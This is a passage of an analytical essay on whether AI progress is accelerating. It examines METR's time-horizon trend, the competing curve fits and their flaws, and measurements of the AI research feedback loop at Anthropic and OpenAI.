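Von Foerster had two thousand years of population estimates to fit, but the best-known series for AI, from the non-profit AI testing organisation METR, starts only in 2019. At that time, the strongest language models could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure used in the series, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

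### METR's time horizon

METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b).

H is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals H. The number b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

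A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate can also be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

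METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at one hour and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In a chart of METR's later results, Poleg gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

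These periods overlap, so the falling doubling times don't show that growth keeps speeding up. One change of pace is enough to explain both shorter figures. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every 3.5 months from then on, the average doubling time from January 2023 to March 2026 would be about 126 days, close to Poleg's 129.

The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same, but an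 error that grew with task length could change it. For example, METR might have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data.

The measure also has an upper limit. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data. In spring 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Adding tasks ten times as long would let METR measure about 13 more months of progress if the horizon doubled every four months, and less if growth were accelerating.

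METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 and presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

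### Hyperbolas fitted to the horizon

METR compared three curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, a hyperbolic fit to the updated data seemed to overturn this result. It used the formula that von Foerster had fitted to population,

H = C/(t* − t)^q,

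where C is a constant and t* is the date of the singularity. For population, the exponent q was close to 1. On any such curve, H doubles each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/q), so each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

| q | Each doubling shorter by | Fitted singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 29% | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 21% | 15 November 2026 |
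| 4 | 16% | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 13% | 11 December 2027 |

The first three dates have passed without a singularity. METR was still measuring horizons of a few hours in late November 2025, and its results a year later were consistent with exponential growth.

The fit looked doubtful from the start because its error kept falling as q rose, all the way to q = 40, where the curve is almost exponential and each doubling takes only 1.7% less time than the last. The early dates came from choosing a small q, based on an analogy with physics and a guess about how soon a singularity would follow once AI could do month-long tasks.

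The comparison with the exponential also contained a mistake. The hyperbola was fitted by minimising errors in the horizon itself and the exponential by minimising errors in its logarithm, but both were then scored on errors in the horizon itself. This favoured the hyperbola, because a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts for far more than a 10% error on a two-minute one, and only the hyperbola had been fitted to match the largest values closely.

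A reanalysis soon corrected this. With q = 2, the hyperbola had a total error of 0.21 and the exponential, as first fitted, had 1.29. When both curves were fitted by minimising the same kind of error, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when both were fitted to logarithms. The original author accepted the correction.

But the reanalysis also found a double exponential that looked almost the same as the exponential over the years with data and rose much faster afterwards. An S-shaped curve fitted as well by eye and predicted much slower growth. The exponential fitted better than one particular hyperbola, but that did not establish that growth would remain exponential.

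### A curve that levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau was at least as plausible. They fitted a sigmoid, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off, to the 15 models that had been the best of their time, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it is steepest, fell on 6 June 2025, so the fit implied that the horizon's growth in hours per month had already peaked.

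This kind of sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the fitted ceiling must have been roughly three to four hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, was about 12 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes, but that change is too small to explain the gap.

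The sigmoid, which levels off, looked better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, because the comparison was flawed. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizon itself and then measured errors in the horizon. The same mistake had made the hyperbola, which rises to infinity, look better than an exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the sigmoid and METR's exponential were not directly comparable, and said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

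Their second model splits the horizon into two parts:

H = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here d is the model's release date, b is the ability of the basic language model and r is the extra ability from training it to reason step by step. Both b and r are sigmoids, r is zero for models without such training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The total stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fell below it.

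The measured time horizon exceeded both curves' forecasts before the curves diverged, so their divergence was not the first test. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time would give about five hours in April 2026, or eight hours if we start from the higher figure on METR's newer tasks. Even the lower end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. METR's November results also show no plateau on coding tasks.

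Ge and colleagues prove that several technologies, each following its own sigmoid, can together produce something like exponential growth when their effects multiply. As one levels off, the next takes over, so growth continues only as long as new technologies arrive, as in Hanson's sequence of economic eras. But in the simple version they analyse, the relative growth rate falls each time a technology levels off. The relative growth rate of METR's time horizon has risen since 2023, so at least one newer technology must have improved it faster than the older ones did.

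### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, popularized the idea of superexponential growth in the horizon. The forecast published with it gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon at that point.

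The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the starting horizon hardly matters on such a curve. The doubling times add up to 40 months whether AI starts with a horizon of one hour or one second. A forecaster who chooses this curve therefore sets the date of the singularity using only the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction in each one after it, and the 10% was not measured.

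Critics of superexponential fits argued that METR's data alone justified giving them at most about 5% of the weight. The forecasters largely agreed that the data could not decide the question and relied on a conceptual argument. They argued that people who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, because they have general skills such as planning and correcting their own mistakes. Once AI systems acquire those skills, each further doubling of their time horizon should be easier than the last. The forecasters also argued that if AI comes to outperform people at everything, its time horizon should be infinite.

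The first part of this argument is plausible but hard to test with tasks that take less than a few days. A weakness of the second part is that METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it does better than people, who also fail at long and difficult tasks. An AI system could therefore be better than every human expert and still have a finite 50% horizon.

Later measurements at first seemed to refute the scenario's curve, then came closer to it, and have since fallen far behind it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025. A reader replied that the superexponential line reached four hours at the end of that year, and doubted that any model would get there in time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than forecast.

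An accelerating curve that is only slightly wrong about one year can be far too high for the next. In Naam's reading of the scenario, AI was completing tasks that take people months by November 2026. He extrapolates METR's 80% horizon from the models' scores on other tests, and his figures imply about nine hours. A working month is about 170 hours, so the curve was too high by a factor of about 19 or more.

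### A one-off speed-up

Growth could have accelerated once without continuing to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability: the logarithm of METR's horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score; a combination of several mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to write machine-learning code without outside tools.

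The table shows what each curve means when fitted to the logarithm of the horizon.

| Curve for the logarithm | Growth of the horizon | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Exponential, with a jump and a new rate | No |
| A line with at most one bend | Exponential, with one change of rate | No |
| A line plus a multiple of t ln t | Slightly faster than exponential | No |
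| Quadratic | As e^(t²) | No |
| A power of t above 1 | As e^(t^p), with p above 1 | No |
| Exponential | Double exponential | No |
| Hyperbola | As e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This is a fairer test than measuring how closely each curve fits the data used to draw it, because a flexible curve can follow random bumps that don't recur.

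Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

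Two straight lines imply a change of pace but no singularity. The pace changed because in late 2024 developers began training models to reason at length and letting them use more computing power on each answer. This change resembles the arrival of a new technology in Ge and colleagues' model more than a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next.

The test doesn't rule out such a loop. Epoch AI reports that several accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, and six months is a short time to tell them apart. Suppose one horizon doubles every four months, and another starts with a four-month doubling but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After six months, they differ by only 3%. The eight curves also don't include the one that the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) would give if A were the horizon. The logarithm of the horizon would then rise as −q ln(t* − t),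 with q = 1/ε, much more gently than the hyperbola that Epoch AI tried.

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas to five other series: scores on a general-knowledge test, the number of tokens a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each series, Pedersen tried many possible singularity dates to find the best fit. The essay is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but its method exposes a common error. For most of the series, the fit kept improving as the date moved further away, because a hyperbola with a distant singularity is almost a straight line. A researcher who stopped searching at 2050 would therefore have mistaken the last date tried for the date of a singularity.

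Only the number of papers on surprising AI behaviour gave a best-fitting date for the hyperbola to reach infinity, in 2034. The share of code had just two observations, so a hyperbola could fit it perfectly whatever the date, and scores on the knowledge test cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot grow without limit. The result suggests that researchers' interest in surprising AI behaviour was accelerating, not that the behaviour itself was. One of the five series could also show such a curve by chance.

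The strongest new evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal models. METR examined Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in pace afterwards. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster growth.

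They rule out a one-time jump in level but not a one-time change in rate. One figure for the pace before October 2025 and one for the pace after cannot show whether it is still rising. An earlier estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7, but its difference from 1.9 is well within the interval. METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the earlier pace may have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for much of this time.

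Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the data, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. To tell a lasting acceleration from a one-off change, researchers need at least a third period in which growth is clearly faster again.

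### Four futures within one measurement

The table gives a worked example of why the shape of the curve is hard to identify. The horizon starts at one hour and first doubles after four months. Each later doubling takes either as long as the one before or a fixed percentage less time.

| Each doubling shorter by | Month 8 | Month 16 | Month 24 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | None |
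| 5% | 4.2 hours | 20 hours | 124 hours | Month 80 |
| 10% | 4.3 hours | 29 hours | 415 hours | Month 40 |
| 15% | 4.6 hours | 50 hours | about 18,400 hours | Month 27 |

At month 16, the steady curve and the curve in which each doubling is 10% shorter than the last differ by a factor of 1.8. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, contains all four values in that column. A single measurement this imprecise could not distinguish a horizon that never becomes infinite from one that becomes infinite 11 months later.

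Additional measurements help, but less than they would if their errors were independent. METR tests every model on much the same tasks, so an error in the human completion time for a long task biases the results for all the strongest models in the same direction, and adding more models does not average it out. Companies with different strengths also release models at irregular intervals, so a single good release can look like the start of a steeper curve.

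The example is also easier than the real problem, because it fixes the first doubling at four months. Researchers have to estimate both the starting pace and the change in pace from the same few observations. If every doubling took 3.3 months, the horizon at month 16 would be 29 hours, the same as if the first took four months and each later one was 10% shorter than the one before. A slightly faster exponential can therefore look like a hyperbola, and only data from further along the curve can distinguish them.

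More precise measurements would narrow the choice among these four curves, but they could not show whether growth will reach infinity in finite time. Even if researchers knew f in dA/dt = f(A) perfectly up to today's level of A, they could extend it beyond that level as A², which leads to a singularity, or as A, which does not. Ord concludes that finite data can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without an assumption about the form of the curve.

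Conversely, even if doubling A has so far less than doubled the pace of progress, growth could still explode once AI systems pass some threshold of ability. Besides measuring the returns, Ord recommends also checking whether they are rising or falling and how much developers can shorten each pass through the feedback loop. Curve fitting can identify a singularity date only after someone has chosen a family of curves, and that choice largely determined the date in *AI 2027* and the 2025 hyperbolic fit.

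### The choice of scale

METR's time horizon rises exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more or less linearly. The two trends are consistent because the index is roughly a logarithm of the horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a horizon that doubles every four months would add 15 points a year to the index.

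An accelerating horizon would also look much less dramatic on the index. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon after 16 months is 80% higher than on the steady curve, but the index is only about four points higher. One day before the singularity, the horizon would have doubled 67 times and the index would have gained about 340 points. Both become infinite at the same moment, but the index would show little of the acceleration until shortly before then.

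*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Without one, anyone can turn a series that keeps rising into a straight line by stretching some parts of its scale and compressing others.

METR's scale appears to be uneven in this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost evenly outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

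A model improving at a steady rate would pass quickly through the easy stretch, and its horizon would seem to accelerate. The best models were in that stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the speed-up. It can't explain the later growth from one hour in February 2025 to about 16 hours in spring 2026. That range is entirely above the easy stretch, and the horizon still doubled about every three and a half months.

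The trend can also depend on which success rate defines the horizon. METR finds similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons, but results from work inside a company can differ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The horizons below come from drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

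| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 3 months |

These figures are rough because two points determine each curve and most of the horizons lie outside the range of the data. Naam, who used more of OpenAI's results and allowed for faulty tasks, also estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The agents became much better at occasionally completing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones. The same seven months of progress could therefore support a forecast of very fast or very slow growth, depending on how reliable the work has to be.

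Even an infinite horizon might mean little, because Ord's point about the average time between failures also applies to METR's measure. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is one hour. If it completes 93.3% of them, the horizon is 10 hours, and at 99.3% it is 100 hours. Going from 99.3% to 100% makes the horizon infinite, though the success rate rises by less than one percentage point. The system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

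Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that disappears when people measure the same thing differently. He also doubts that a longer horizon alone would shorten each pass of the feedback loop, because the horizon measures how long a task AI can handle, not how fast AI works.

A variation on METR's measure has already come close to a singularity of this kind. Here the horizon is the longest task on which an AI model succeeds more often than the people METR tested. People's success rate falls more slowly than the AI's as tasks get longer, so the two curves cross. The task length at which they cross becomes infinite when the curves fall equally fast. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, while METR's ordinary 50% horizon was a little over five hours. If better-motivated people had done about twice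 as well on the longest tasks, the curves would have crossed at 36 minutes.

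## Measuring the feedback loop inside AI laboratories

Curves fitted to test scores can't show why AI is improving, but the companies that build it can observe the feedback loop directly. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how they use AI in their own research. Such figures can describe automation (the share of research work that AI systems do) or speed-up (how much faster research goes as a result). Whether growth runs away depends instead on feedback strength, meaning whether each gain in AI leads to a larger gain in the next round.

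A laboratory could automate all of its programming and speed up its research only slightly, because its staff spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Its research could also become ten times as fast and then stop accelerating.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with eight colleagues in September 2026, expresses feedback strength in quantities that a company could measure. Its basic model has two production functions, one for how human researchers and AI systems improve algorithmic efficiency (A), and one for how A and the computing power used for training determine AI capabilities.

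Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if A grows at a higher percentage rate the higher it already is, even though human labour and computing power stay the same. This requires a 1% rise in A to increase dA/dt by more than 1%. Let m be the percentage by which a 1% rise in A increases capabilities, and s the percentage by which a 1% rise in capabilities increases research effort. In Jones's idea production function, a 1% rise in A then adds λsm per cent to dA/dt through extra effort and 1 − β per cent directly. The total exceeds 1 when λsm is greater than β, or

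r × s × m > 1,

where r is λ/β. If AI systems do all the research and their effective number is proportional to A, s × m equals 1, which leaves the threshold r = 1. While people still do much of the work, s may be much smaller, so r alone doesn't settle the matter.

The calibration measures capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the index is roughly logarithmic, s becomes the percentage by which one extra point raises research effort. The threshold follows in three steps:

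1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research inputs, so r is about 1.
2. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. If better algorithms help as much as more compute, m is 6.5.
3. The condition r × s × m > 1 then requires s to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under this calibration, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

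Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current gain per point over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas meeting the threshold over the whole period would have required research effort to rise nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

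They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than staff productivity does.

But 9% is an average, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The result is also sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year. The table shows the thresholds for several rates in this range if research inputs triple each year.

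| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6.3 times | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which corresponds to growth of 6.3 times a year. At that rate, the threshold is about equal to the present estimate. With tenfold growth, the loop would already be above the threshold. However, faster algorithmic progress may partly reflect faster growth in inputs, which would bring r back down. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends heavily on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, not only on how useful AI is to researchers.

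The calibration also leaves out economic feedback. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys more computers and data, which improve AI further. Including this loop would make acceleration easier to sustain, but it works more slowly than a loop through software alone.

### How researchers have estimated r

In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that if AI automated AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025) examined the data behind such claims in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and found the data weak.

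They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, then compared the growth in effort with the estimated growth in software efficiency in each field. If efficiency doubles when effort doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2.

Chan and colleagues took their exponents from the central estimates of r, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1.

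Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of effort, using OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. In natural logarithms, these growth rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight because they guessed that it took about two thirds of the research budget. The calculation is

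r ≈ 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate of r is just below the threshold, while the estimate from paper counts is above it. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

A larger problem is that computing power grew quickly during these years, whereas in a software explosion only the artificial workforce would grow. If compute keeps two thirds of the weight, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only a third of a per cent, so Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three. All the central values then fall below 1, and only the interval for language models still extends above 1, to 1.07. But this correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and the evidence on whether AI labour can replace experiments is contradictory.

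The estimates have other biases, in different directions. Counting only language papers leaves out some of the research effort, because language models also use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so including more of it would raise the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements, including the transformer, help mainly in large training runs. Some of the progress credited to software may therefore have depended on growing compute, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

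### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Most of the companies' published figures measure automation.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday in research | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

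The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3 by August, but no measured area had reached AL5.

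Anthropic built the index from internal documents and Slack messages, so it may give too much weight to work that leaves a written trail. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be just measurement error, but small changes in the index will be hard to interpret.

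OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday, so 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday means that agents ran about three times as many hours as people worked. The agents did not necessarily do three times as much research, because eight hours spent on a useless idea count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore describe these figures as operational indicators, not estimates of research labour or of r.

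OpenAI also announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to work alone or to choose what to study. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

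Agents have removed some obstacles. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the next bottlenecks.

In OpenAI's results on real research tasks, the length of task its agents can handle at a 50% success rate more than doubled between March and October 2026. Naam reads these results as showing almost no progress, which is true at an 80% success rate but not at 50%. Agents that succeed half the time can still be useful if people can check their work easily, but a self-improvement loop without human supervision would need much more reliable agents.

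Some evidence also suggests that AI's judgment is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Making a good decision at one point in a project is a narrower skill than carrying the project through to a result that other researchers accept.

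### How much faster research has become

If the work left to people cannot be skipped, it limits how much automation can speed up research. If AI completed 26% of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI completed 90%, research would go ten times as fast, so automating the last few kinds of work could speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones.

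The amount of code engineers write is a poor measure of research speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but longer code isn't necessarily better, and writing code is only one step in research. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

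People asked directly about their productivity in surveys may not know the answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report that predates Mythos Preview, warns that METR's own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticises the report for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI automates all of it.

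Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observes among its staff, or about a fortyfold gain if the observed one is fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that progress would much more than double if everyone worked 40 times as fast, and guesses that a fivefold increase would be enough to double it.

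Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much labour matters compared with computing power. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labour productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of 0.19 and Redwood's implies 0.43. A true fourfold gain in productivity would then make progress 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast by Redwood's, less than a doubling in both cases.

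METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but this figure does not isolate AI's contribution. It also includes the effects of more computing power and human ideas.

### Heavy automation without runaway growth

Automation could make a laboratory's research much faster even if r is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so r is 0.8. If AI systems take over all the research and immediately provide ten times as much labour as the human staff did, progress becomes 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast. Each doubling of A then slows growth by 13%, because the larger workforce doesn't fully make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

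If A had been doubling every 4.5 months, it would now take about 27 months to increase 10,000-fold, instead of 60. Growth would not fall back to its original rate until then. Outsiders would see full automation and unusually fast progress for more than two years, although the loop would be weakening throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues describe other ways for a "growth spurt" to end. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process 1,000 times as efficient would cut the total cost by only about half. A process may also be near its limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold.

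A shortage of experiments can also cap the gain if labour and compute are complements. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through one formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

The loop could also run away in a narrow field. AI might become ever better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, without improving as quickly at work that needs taste or real-world data. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but the wider economy would not accelerate to a similar degree. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow kind of runaway more likely in the near term, though they say it could lead to discoveries that speed up everything else.

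### What would show r above 1

The clearest sign that r exceeded 1 would be a growth rate of A that kept rising over several generations of AI systems while those systems did all the research and the supply of computers stayed the same. A single jump in the growth rate would not be enough, since the hypothetical laboratory also had one. If people still did some of the research, a sustained rise with constant staff would show that r × s × m exceeded 1, but not that r alone did.

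Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying computers for this measurement, but one could reserve a fixed set of machines and let successive models improve training on them. METR has run a small, related test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. This suggests that running agents for longer yields little, but it doesn't show how much a better model would add.

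A randomised trial could measure how much a newer model increases research output. A company might give some teams Opus 4.7 and others Opus 4.8, then compare how much research they completed. The trial would need to detect a difference of about 15%, which is small compared with the usual differences between research teams. If the output of similar teams typically varied by 50%, the trial would need about 175 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Comparing models several points apart would require fewer teams, but would give only the average effect over the whole gap.

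Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to measure how strongly progress depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well, possibly using AI agents instead of people to save money. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, though this has the same weaknesses as other surveys.

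Spending records offer another test. If a company divides its budget efficiently, s equals the share it spends on running AI researchers multiplied by the value of one index point relative to running more copies. Estimates of that value range from 0.15 to 0.3. With r at 1 and the higher value, the loop would sustain itself only if more than half of the research budget went to running AI researchers. With the lower value, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. The calculation is rough because these values come from two separate studies of older models.

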